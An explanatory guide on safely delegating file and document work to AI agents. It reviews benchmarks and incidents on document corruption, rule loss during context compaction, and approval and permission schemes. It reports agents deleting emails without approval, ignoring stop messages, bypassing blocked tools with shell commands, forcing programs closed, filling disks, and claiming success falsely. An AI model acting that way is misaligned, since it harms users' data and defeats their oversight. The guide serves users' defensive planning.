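The instruction already forbids deletion, so the agent moves whatever it considers rubbish to a quarantine folder, keeping the original subfolders so that files with the same name don't overwrite each other. The user empties the folder herself after a month or so, which gives her time to notice any file the agent wrongly judged to be temporary, empty or a duplicate. Quarantined files still take up disk space, a minor drawback unless the disk is nearly full. Truly empty folders can stay, or the agent can remove them with `rmdir`.

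At the end, the number of files should satisfy

$$\text{files after} = \text{files before} + \text{files the agent created}$$

For the example folder, the result might be 40 files in "Tax 2025", 590 in "Photos", 420 in "Letters", 185 in "Spreadsheets", 610 in "Other", 35 in "To check", 105 in quarantine and 15 left in place. That is 2,000 files, or 2,001 with the log. Hidden files that the computer creates automatically can change the total slightly, so both counts should exclude them.

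The number of files can be correct even when some have been lost. For example, the total would match if the agent overwrote four documents and created four new files that it didn't mention. A second manifest lets the user check for this. Moving or renaming a file doesn't change its checksum, so every checksum in the first manifest should appear in the second just as many times. If one is missing, the agent has overwritten, edited or deleted that file, and the user can find the original in her copy at the path listed in the first manifest.

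## Editing and converting documents

A checksum shows whether an agent has changed a file, but not whether it made the right change. If the example user asks for a new column in her list of donations, the checksum will change whether the agent only adds the column or also alters an amount on line 40. The likely errors depend on how the agent makes the edit.

### Rewriting the whole text or changing part of it

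An agent can edit a document by writing out a complete new version and saving it over the old one. To correct one date in a 300-line list this way, the model has to reproduce the other 299 lines too. It generates them like any other text, so nothing forces them to match the original. It may skip a line, change a figure, repeat an entry, "correct" an unusual surname or stop before the end. The result usually reads well, so a user who only skims it won't notice such errors.

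In a targeted edit, the agent writes a command or script that changes only certain words, lines or cells. The typical error is a change in the wrong place or in too many places. Replacing "May" with "June" throughout a letter also turns Mrs Mayer into Mrs Juneer. A script that reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April when the bank meant 4 March gets every such date wrong. These errors follow a pattern, which makes them easier to find and reverse, but one faulty line can affect hundreds of entries. If the search text isn't in the file, nothing changes, and the agent may still report success.

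Scripts can also damage Word and Excel files when saving them, because some programming libraries drop charts, pictures or macros that they can't handle. The agent can avoid this by using screen control to edit the file in Word or Excel, but this is slower.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how well documents survive a series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, includes the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A model first splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers can score the work without preparing a correct answer for each edit. Other tasks for this ledger include converting the amounts to euros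 and back, and splitting it by the person who received each reimbursement.

The benchmark has 310 such work environments in 52 fields, from recipes and subtitles to crystallography and Python code. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require. In the main test, 19 models received all of this as text and wrote out the changed files without tools. Each run consisted of ten edits and their reversals, for a total of 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output.

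For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g does. The score after *k* interactions is

$$RS@k(s)=\text{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where *s* is the original, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1 (shown below as a percentage).

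| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A large loss is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. On average, the 19 models lost half the content by this measure, and the three strongest lost a quarter.

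### Most of the damage comes from a few edits

If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share of the remaining content in every interaction, the loss each time would have been

$$1-0.715^{1/20}\approx 1.7\%$$

But it lost 5.7% in the first two interactions and less than one point in the last two. At the initial rate, it would have finished at about 56% instead of 71.5%.

The slowdown is partly due to the test's design. Most documents have fewer than ten different edits, so the later rounds repeat earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times, but only 67% when the edits varied. Even with repetition, GPT-5.4's score was down to 58.7% after 100 interactions and was still falling.

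An average also doesn't show what happens in a single run. Large losses made up about 81% of GPT-5.4's total degradation, and many of its other round trips left the document nearly intact. About 86% of its runs got through the first round trip without a large loss, but only 45% got through all ten. A user who finds the first two edits perfect therefore has little reason to stop checking.

When stronger models damage a document, they mostly get content wrong rather than delete it. Laban and colleagues compared the number of entries, ingredients or similar items before and after the edits in 38 of the fields. Deletions accounted for 70–73% of the damage in the weakest models, but only 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. So a file with the right length and number of rows can still contain many errors.

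Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% on it after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did somewhat better on repetitive and numerical documents than on prose, but tables aren't necessarily safe. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% on structured records, the category that includes ledgers, compared with 97.3% on science and engineering files.

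Longer documents degraded more. The researchers took documents from five fields, cut them to different lengths, and had GPT-5.4 make the same edits to each version. After two interactions, it scored 97.3% at 1,000 tokens and 90.1% at 10,000 tokens, which is perhaps 15 pages of prose. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. The individual figures are rough because there were only five documents at each length, but the gap after 20 interactions is large.

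Irrelevant files did more harm as the number of interactions grew. Without them, GPT-5.4's score was only 0.4 points higher after two interactions but 6.3 points higher after 20 (77.8% instead of 71.5%). The example user can avoid some of this harm by giving the agent only the donation list, not the whole tax folder.

### Why the tools didn't help

Four models also did the work as agents, with tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four scored lower than they had without the tools.

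| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

The programmer Simon Willison was suspicious of this result. In Hacker News' *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, he calls reading and writing whole files "just round-tripping with an extra step". This describes GPT-4.1 well, since it made 75% of its edits by writing out files. It fits GPT-5.4 less well, since that model used code for about half of its edits. Still, the agents lacked a tool for replacing text in place, which many coding agents have.

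The two models that used code most also lost the least by switching to tools, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Running code also isn't always a targeted edit, because a script can contain the whole new text. The experiment therefore can't show how much safer targeted edits are. The researchers also left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and those are the tasks where targeted edits should help most.

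### Microsoft's clarification

The paper attracted much attention, and in May 2026 Microsoft published a clarification by its authors. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified harness that doesn't measure whether users get what they need. It says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools, and puts the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models and below 1% for Python.

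The point about the harness is reasonable, but Microsoft gives no measurements of a production system. A user can't assume her agent compares the old and new versions of a document unless the agent's maker says it does or she asks it to.

The scores could be too pessimistic for ordinary work, because few people have an agent make ten edits and undo each one. They could also be too optimistic, because undoing an edit can hide a mistake. If the model puts a train ticket in the "Food" file when it splits the ledger, the ticket returns to its place by date when the model merges the files, and the score can still be perfect. The models also carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo.

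All the documents were plain text, so the results don't cover formulas, page layout or tracked changes. The newest model tested dates from March 2026. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so later models probably do better.

### The overwritten row

A purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0* shows how a targeted edit can go wrong. An accountant asks the agent to check her colleagues' purchase requests against a manager's rules and enter the approved ones in an Excel workbook. The agent is supposed to add these as new rows and leave a protected row unchanged.

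An Excel file is a compressed package of files written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. GPT-5.5 edited the XML directly rather than opening the workbook in a spreadsheet program. It overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Excel's cell locks would not have prevented this, because they apply only to edits made in Excel. MiniMax M3 also changed the row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval that arrived in a message during the run.

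GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code and direct file changes in 77 of the 108 tasks. This is fast, but a script that edits the underlying file has to follow rules that the spreadsheet program would otherwise apply, such as adjusting formulas when a row moves.

In one task, an agent repeatedly forced the office program LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 forced programs to close in 11 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 12. A user could lose unsaved work this way, so it is safer to save and close her own documents before a run.

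### Converting a file

Some conversions discard information even when they work correctly. Saving an Excel sheet as CSV, a plain-text table format, keeps the values but drops the formulas, the formatting and any other sheets. When Excel opens the CSV file, it may turn the account number 004512 into 4512. A PDF stores the position of text on a page, so a program that converts it to Word has to guess where paragraphs and table cells begin.

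A conversion can also look right but not be usable. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* required an animated presentation built from editable objects, using techniques shown in a video tutorial. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and identified the techniques, but delivered a series of finished images, which might have looked fine but contained no objects anyone could edit. Similarly, if the example user asks for "an Excel version" of a bank statement, an agent could paste a picture of the statement into a workbook. She should say what she wants to do with the file, such as add up the amounts.

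If a conversion program exists, the agent should use it instead of retyping the contents. LibreOffice can turn a folder of Word files into PDFs with one command, without the model reproducing any of the text. Scans are harder because the text has to be read from an image. An amount can still look plausible when a 3 has been misread as an 8, so the user has to compare the important figures with the scan.

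Image generators are a poor choice for tidying up photographed receipts because they produce a new picture. Laban and colleagues tested nine of them on six photographs, using a different similarity measure, and none scored above 65% after making one edit and then reversing it. An ordinary image program can crop or rotate a receipt without redrawing the numbers.

### Editing a document safely

As with moving files, the user should first save a copy that the agent can't change. If she needs several versions, the agent should make each one from the original. For instance, if she wants one version of a ledger in euros and another split by category, the agent should split the original rather than the euro version, so that any conversion errors don't carry over.

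For a change to her donation list, she could write:

> Work on a copy called "donations-edited.xlsx". Use a script to change only the cells in the "Category" column, and don't rewrite the rest of the sheet. Before you save, tell me how many cells you will change. Then run a second script that compares the copy with the original and lists every cell that differs. Give me the number of rows and the total of the "Amount" column in both files.

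A user who asks the agent how many changes it plans to make can catch a search that matches too much text or none. If she expects 14 changes and the agent reports 140, she can stop it before it saves the file.

A program should do the comparison, because models are bad at judging whether two versions match. When GPT-5.4 judged documents from the benchmark, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the field-specific scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For versions of similar length, the correlation was only 0.47. Models used as judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly. For Word files, the user can run Word's Compare function.

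Row counts and totals take seconds to check, but each misses some errors. Suppose the agent splits a ledger of 120 entries by category, and a script then combines the new files and compares them with the original:

| Error | Number of entries | Grand total | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 entry is missing | 119 | $40 too low | One missing line |
| $84 became $48 | 120 | $36 too low | One changed line |
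| Two entries have each other's amounts | 120 | Correct | Two changed lines |
| A donation is in the "Travel" file | 120 | Correct | No difference |

None of the checks catch the misfiled donation, because the agent copied the entry correctly but put it in the wrong category. If the user knows from her receipts that she gave $600 to charity, she can compare that with the total of the "Donations" file. Otherwise she has to read the entries in each category, or at least in those that affect her tax.

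## What goes wrong in long runs

Even an easy job can go wrong if it takes long enough. An agent may sort files correctly for an hour, but by the second hour the record of the run may no longer contain the user's rules, a website may have logged the agent out, or the laptop may have gone to sleep.

### How compaction works

When the record of a run gets too long for the context window, the harness compacts it:

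1. The harness counts the tokens in the record as the run goes on.
2. Once the count reaches a set limit, the harness pauses the agent and asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far.
3. The summary replaces the older part of the record, or all of it.
4. The agent resumes from the summary.

Harnesses usually compact the record when it fills 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Some compact much earlier because models become less accurate as the record grows, according to *Slipstream* (2026). AWS's *Compaction* gives a default limit of 150,000 tokens. In the example job, the agent looks at 758 scans and photographs, which come to 1.1 million tokens at 1,500 tokens each. With the AWS default, the harness would compact the record seven or eight times for the images alone.

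*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, each new summary builds on the previous one. If one summary leaves something out, later summaries will lack it too, unless the agent comes across it again, for instance in a file.

Suppose the example user had written a shorter instruction: "Sort my Downloads folder, put everything for my 2025 tax return in 'Tax 2025', and clear out old installers and duplicates. Ask me before deleting anything." Partway through, the model might write this summary:

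> The goal is to sort Downloads, collect 2025 tax documents in "Tax 2025", and clear out old installers and duplicates. The agent has listed 2,000 files, moved 31 tax documents, and sorted 640 other files into "Photos" and "Letters". It still has to sort the remaining 1,329 files, then clear out installers and duplicates.

Everything in the summary is correct, and the agent can easily continue from it. But the summary omits the user's last sentence, so the final step now looks like permission to delete.

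Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The model can continue without the rule "Ask me before deleting", but it needs the rule to do the task correctly. The agent can recover most other omitted details from the disk. If the summary left out the "Photos" folder, the next listing would show it, but no file in Downloads contains the user's rule.

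Some harnesses keep the first instruction. The one in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original request, the agent's latest action and the result of that action next to the summary. This would have kept the rule in the example, but not a rule that the user sent an hour into the run.

### How often rules disappear

Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming jobs with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The harness included an explicit instruction to put constraints in each summary, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

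The first summary dropped 31% of the rules, and at that rate almost none would have survived to the tenth. The actual loss was slower, partly because the models differed so much. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. For the models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores, so a user who judges a run by its results may not notice that rules are missing.

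The same study examined 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with Claude Code. The programmers had given 269 instructions before compactions, and the summaries that followed preserved 81% of them. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A language model judged which instructions had survived. When a second model judged them, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

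Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping an average of 17% of the rules. They mostly tested smaller models and inserted the rules into long, unrelated conversations, where a rule probably looks less important than it would in a real job. On one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the record was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000.

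Stronger wording helped a little. With one model and summary prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0%. Repeating a rule or placing it near the end of the conversation also helped, but neither guaranteed that the rule would survive.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported that an OpenClaw agent had lost her original instruction during compaction. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction.

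She then tried to stop it by chat. A screenshot shows "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to end the program on the Mac mini running the agent.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation and may not be the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. The extent of the damage is also unclear, since the incident database records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. A chat message may not be enough to stop an agent, so anyone who leaves one running should find out beforehand how to stop the program itself.

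Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the case. An agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

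### Lost rules and ignored rules

An agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in the record, or even though it is still there. Both happened in the inbox experiment, where the agent deleted messages in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) made a similar comparison with office tasks, such as sending an email that a company rule forbids.

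| Experiment | Broke the rule when the summary kept it | Broke the rule when the summary lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 2 of 25 sessions (8%) | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) |
| Office tasks (Chen) | 0 of 18 runs | 40% of 63 runs |

When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some remained, perhaps because the same summaries could still describe the job as deleting emails. In Chen's test of seven newer models, repeating the rule after every compaction eliminated the violations and took only about 47 tokens.

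Chen also found that violations after compaction rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing secrets. "Ask before deleting old installers" is closer to an arbitrary rule, since deleting old installers is normally helpful. These figures come from deliberately short summaries. The rule survived 88% of the time when the summary could use 300 words, and 23% of the time when it could use only 15.

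Where the rule is stated also matters. In a smaller test with three models, violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message (the maker's or operator's standing instructions), which the harness kept. They rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. Saving a rule to an agent's memory therefore doesn't protect it unless the harness reloads that memory after compaction.

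If a rule might get lost, the user needs a copy of it outside the conversation. In Claude Code, a file of standing instructions can serve this purpose, since most of the content loaded at the start reloads after compaction, according to Anthropic. OpenClaw's documentation says that it restores sections of the instruction file only if the user has turned this on. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the rules from the user's messages in a separate list and attach the list to each summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules.

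The example user can get a similar effect with a file, "rules.txt", that the agent rereads before each batch of 200 files. However, a summary can omit the instruction to reread the file. To avoid this, she can ask the agent to have its sorting script print the rules after every batch. The harness then adds them to the record each time the script runs.

A notes file helps less when the agent has a rule but ignores it. The 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues include both kinds of failure. One of the agents said it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but more reminders clearly would not have reliably prevented the mistake.

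The better remedy for an ignored rule is to have the harness enforce it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, it recommends a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook also works for a lost rule, since it doesn't depend on the record. But the harness can enforce only what a program can check. It can block a deletion or an email, but it can't enforce "treat every letter from Henderson as a tax document", so rules like that still have to go in the notes file.

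The user can find out which kind of failure this is by asking the agent to list its current rules without opening any file. If the deletion rule isn't on the list, the agent has probably lost that rule. If the rule is listed but the agent has just broken it, she should stop the run and set a technical limit before continuing.

### Working from an out-of-date picture

Several failures described in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the benchmark of 108 long jobs, can happen even if no summary drops a rule. In the purchase-order task, while the agent is working on one request, a team-chat message replaces a rule it has already read. A further correction then changes the budget and the list of permitted vendors. Agents tended to treat these messages as irrelevant. Once an early decision had become part of the plan, agents often didn't fully correct it in response to later evidence.

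Ten of the 108 tasks change in this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had partial scores of about 45% on them, compared with about 49% overall, so missed messages seem to lower scores by only a few points on average. A missed message can still ruin a particular job, because an order that exceeds the new budget is wrong even if every other detail is correct. If the example user changes her mind during a run, stopping the agent and giving it a complete revised instruction is safer than adding a message that may not change its plan.

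In the reimbursement task, Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence from one program to another through a long series of screens, but the daily allowances and attachments were no longer exactly right when it submitted the claim. Agents often keep such details only in their own notes, which get shorter and less precise as the run goes on. They would do better to save each amount and its source to a file as soon as they find them, then copy the amount from the file into the form.

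Another problem with screen control is that the model chooses where to click from a screenshot that may already be out of date. On a travel-booking site in the benchmark, a pop-up advertisement kept moving. The agent could see the close button, but the button had moved by the time the harness clicked. A person can click a moving button without thinking about it. Of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents, and moving windows were one of the reasons.

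The same thing can happen on the user's own machine if a notification appears or she opens a window while the agent works. It helps to leave the computer alone during screen control and to have the agent use commands for files where possible. Compaction can make the problem worse if the summary preserves old button positions. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness that removes these positions for this reason.

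Agents rarely correct such errors. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% of its activity on recovering from errors and about 3% on repairing them, and every model spent less than 7% on the two combined. Sometimes the agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

A user can schedule checks instead of leaving them to the agent's judgement, though the agent may still miss some mistakes. For the example folder, one such check is the file count after each batch. When filling in a form, the agent could reread every field on the screen and compare it with the file of amounts before pressing "Submit".

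### What agents do at an obstacle

When agents are denied access to something, they often look for another way in instead of asking for permission. *OSWORLD 2.0* examines 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7 on each of the 108 tasks. In about 33% of tasks, the agent bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% it read data that applications normally hide from users.

Some detours of this kind are harmless, and renaming files by command instead of through the visible interface is often the better method. But an agent that bypasses a program's screens may also miss its warnings and confirmation questions. The researchers are concerned that the agents tended to force their way past temporary difficulties when they could have paused or asked for help. The percentages describe the agents' methods and don't show how often they did damage.

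In the example folder, the obstacles might be a PDF with a password, a folder the agent has no permission to read, or a file that another program has open. The agent might search the rest of the disk for the password, which the user never intended. A general order not to work around problems leaves it to the agent to decide what counts as a workaround. It is clearer to name the likely obstacles and give the agent something permitted to do instead:

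> If a file needs a password, is open in another program or can't be read, leave it where it is, list it in "problems.txt" with the reason, and go on to the next file. Don't look for passwords, change permissions or close programs. If more than 20 files in a row have problems, stop.

Agents can also create their own obstacles. In an audio-mixing task, an agent saw that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, but it prioritized finishing the mix and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. The free space fell to zero, which could have crashed the system.

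Unpacking archives, turning scans into searchable PDFs or making a second copy of the folder can take many gigabytes of extra disk space, though sorting files within one disk needs almost none. If the disk fills, a program may save only the first part of a file, or the sorting script may fail to write its log. The user can check the free space before leaving and tell the agent to stop if less than, say, 10 GB remains.

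### When the work is split between cloud and desktop

An agent that plans in the cloud and acts on a laptop depends on both machines and the connection between them. If the laptop goes to sleep, the model may not be told why its command got no response. The harness may report an error even if the command finished just before the laptop went to sleep, or resumes when it wakes up.

The agent can't assume that the last command failed. For file moves, it can work out what happened from the sorting script's log, which records the old and new paths before each move. The last move logged may not have happened, so the agent has to look for the file at both paths.

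| Old location | New location | Likely explanation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| File is there | Empty | The move never happened | Move the file |
| Empty | File is there | The move succeeded | Go on to the next file |
| File is there | File is there | An interrupted copy, or another file with the same name | Leave both and compare their checksums |
| Empty | Empty | Someone moved the file, or it is lost | Stop and tell the user |

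An interrupted move is most likely to leave two files when the new folder is on a different disk, because the computer copies the file before it removes the original. The copy may be incomplete, so an agent that deletes the original as a duplicate could destroy the only complete version.

An expired login can be harder to notice than a sleeping laptop. Suppose the agent is downloading twelve monthly statements from a bank's website and the session ends after the fourth. The website may respond to the other eight requests with its login page, and a script may save each copy under a name such as "september.pdf", so the folder still contains the expected twelve files. The user or the agent can catch this by opening the files or comparing their checksums, since the eight login pages would normally have the same checksum. Even if the agent notices the problem at once, it may have to wait for the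 user to enter a code from her phone, so it is best to do the steps that need a login first, while she is still there.

The cloud and local copies of a file can also stop matching. Suppose the agent uploads the user's donation list to its cloud computer at nine. At eleven, she adds a $200 donation to the copy on her laptop, and at noon the agent saves its finished version over hers. The new entry is lost, although neither of them made a mistake in editing the list. The same can happen if the product temporarily moves a task to the cloud because the laptop isn't responding.

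To prevent this, the agent should record the local file's checksum when it makes the copy and calculate it again before saving anything back. If the checksums differ, someone has changed the file, and the agent should save its version under another name. Deciding in advance which copy counts as the real one also helps. A synchronisation service such as OneDrive or Dropbox won't settle this by itself, because it may keep both versions or pass the newer one on to every device.

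### Sending something twice

A week after the folder job, the user asks the agent to email the tax documents to Henderson. The connection fails at an awkward moment:

| Time | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent asks the mail service to send the email | A request to send |
| 10:02 | The mail service sends it | Nothing yet |
| 10:03 | The connection drops before the confirmation arrives | "Error: no response" |
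| 10:04 | The agent tries again, and the service sends a second email | "Sent" |

The agent correctly reports that it has sent the documents, but Henderson gets them twice. He will probably just delete one of the emails. But if the agent had been paying the user's $1,800 tax bill, she would have paid $3,600 and had to ask for a refund. If it had been filing her return, the tax office might have treated the second submission as a correction of the first.

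An agent that never retries can leave work undone, because the same error message appears whether the request or its confirmation was lost. Suppose the agent emails 200 invoices. Two requests get lost on the way to the mail service and two confirmations get lost on the way back, so the agent sees four identical errors. If it retries all four, two customers get the invoice twice. If it retries none, two others never get it.

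Compaction can also make an agent repeat an action. If a summary lists the email under "next steps" after the agent has already sent it, the agent will send it again. If the summary says "emailed Henderson" when the record showed only a request and an error, he may never receive the documents. In any long run, it is sensible to keep planned, attempted and confirmed actions separate in summaries, as the *NorthCUA* harness prompts its model to do. For example, its model distinguishes between issuing a command to export a file and seeing the saved file.

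Some steps are safe to repeat. "Set the category in row 12 to Donation" gives the same result however often the agent does it, and so does "create the folder if it doesn't exist". But "add a row", "increase every number by 1" and "send" have a further effect each time they are repeated. The agent can often make such a step safe to repeat. For example, it can give each donation a receipt number and add a row only if that number isn't in the list yet.

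An email needs a little more, because the agent has to look outside its own record to find out whether the first attempt worked. The user could write:

> Put the reference "TAX-2025-01" in the subject line. Before you send the email, write the reference and "trying" in a file called "sent.txt". When the mail service confirms, change "trying" to "sent". If you ever find "trying" in the file, don't send the email again. Search the Sent folder for the reference. If the email is there, change the entry to "sent". If it isn't, leave it and tell me.

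The agent has to write "trying" before it sends the email, because otherwise an interruption between sending and writing would leave no record of the first attempt. The file also survives compaction, but it only helps if the agent reads it before sending anything. The last sentence is there because a Sent folder can take a while to update, so an empty search result doesn't prove that the email wasn't sent.

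Some payment services can prevent duplicate payments. The program requesting a payment attaches a unique number, and if the same number arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of charging twice. An agent clicking through a bank's website usually can't supply such a number. It can fill in the payment form while the user is away, but she should check the account for an earlier payment before submitting the form herself.

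## Setting permissions and choosing what to approve

The harness or the operating system enforces permissions, so they still apply when the model loses or ignores a rule. Users can choose from five main arrangements, and many products combine several.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | Whatever she recognises as wrong | Damage that the prompt doesn't show, and anything she approves out of habit | Possibly hundreds per run |
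| Standing permission for a folder or app | Access to other folders and apps, if the limit also covers commands | Mistakes inside the folder | Few |
| An automatic reviewer stops risky actions | Many openly destructive commands and attempts to send data out | Bad sorting, and damage hidden in a script | Few, but a run may stop until she answers |
| A sandbox | Access to files and network addresses outside its limits | Everything inside its limits | None until the agent needs something outside |
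| Staging | Any change to a file, if she notices it in the final review | Emails, payments and other effects outside the file system | One review at the end |

### Approving every action

An approval prompt is a request that the user allow an action before the harness carries it out. A user who reviews every action can in principle stop any mistake. But if the agent moves the 2,000 example files one at a time and she spends five seconds on each prompt, the approvals will take her nearly three hours, and she might as well sort the files herself. If the agent moves them all with one script, she may get a single prompt that shows only `python3 sort.py`, without listing which files will move or where.

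People who see many permission prompts tend to approve them without reading, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they do object when they can see what the agent intends.

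Anthropic also tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a prepared environment. At some point in each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

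Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. A user with family photographs in the folder would probably read more carefully. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. The testers also added very little to the automatic review, catching 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

Even an attentive user can't judge an approval prompt that leaves out the important part. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 31 of the 290 reports they collected. They also show a prompt from Codex, which needed to replace one word in one file. Codex put the edit inside a longer command with a check, an error message and a search, and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that changes the file. Accepting that offer would have allowed the same kind of edit to any file.

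In another 80 reports, the user had chosen to let actions run without approval prompts. One person turned off the deletion protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do but interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study quoted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. They step in when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is a sensible use of attention, but it requires someone at the screen.

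### Standing permissions and command filters

With a standing permission, the user decides once that the agent may use a certain folder, app or type of command. In Cowork, for example, the user connects the folders that Claude may work in. This choice has mattered more since October 2026, when new tasks on Anthropic's individual plans began running on the company's servers instead of the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that these tasks can reach local files only through the desktop app and only in connected folders.

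A folder permission doesn't stop an agent from sorting files badly inside the folder, and it may not cover terminal commands. Many harnesses give the agent built-in tools for reading and editing files, and check each use of those tools against the user's rules. A terminal command can often do the same thing without that check. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 reports. In some, the harness blocked the agent from opening a file with the built-in tool, and the agent then printed the file's contents with `cat`.

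Harnesses compare commands with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. Even filters with more than 100 rules are easy to get around, often by accident. A filter that blocks `rm` won't stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that deletes the same file.

Rules can also be too permissive. A user who tells the harness to allow every command that starts with `python` has allowed almost anything, because a Python script can delete, overwrite or upload files. According to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules covered a whole programming language.

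### Why a command's text doesn't show its effect

The text of a command is usually a program's name and a few options or file names, but its effect also depends on what the program contains, what is on the disk and which folder the command runs in. In the "Taxes" example, the same `mv` command could either move a file or rename it. So a longer list of patterns can't solve the problem, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

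*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for removing a software project's temporary files and rebuilding it. A file in the project defines what `clean` deletes. In one project the command deletes only files that the next build recreates, while in another it deletes the source code and its history.

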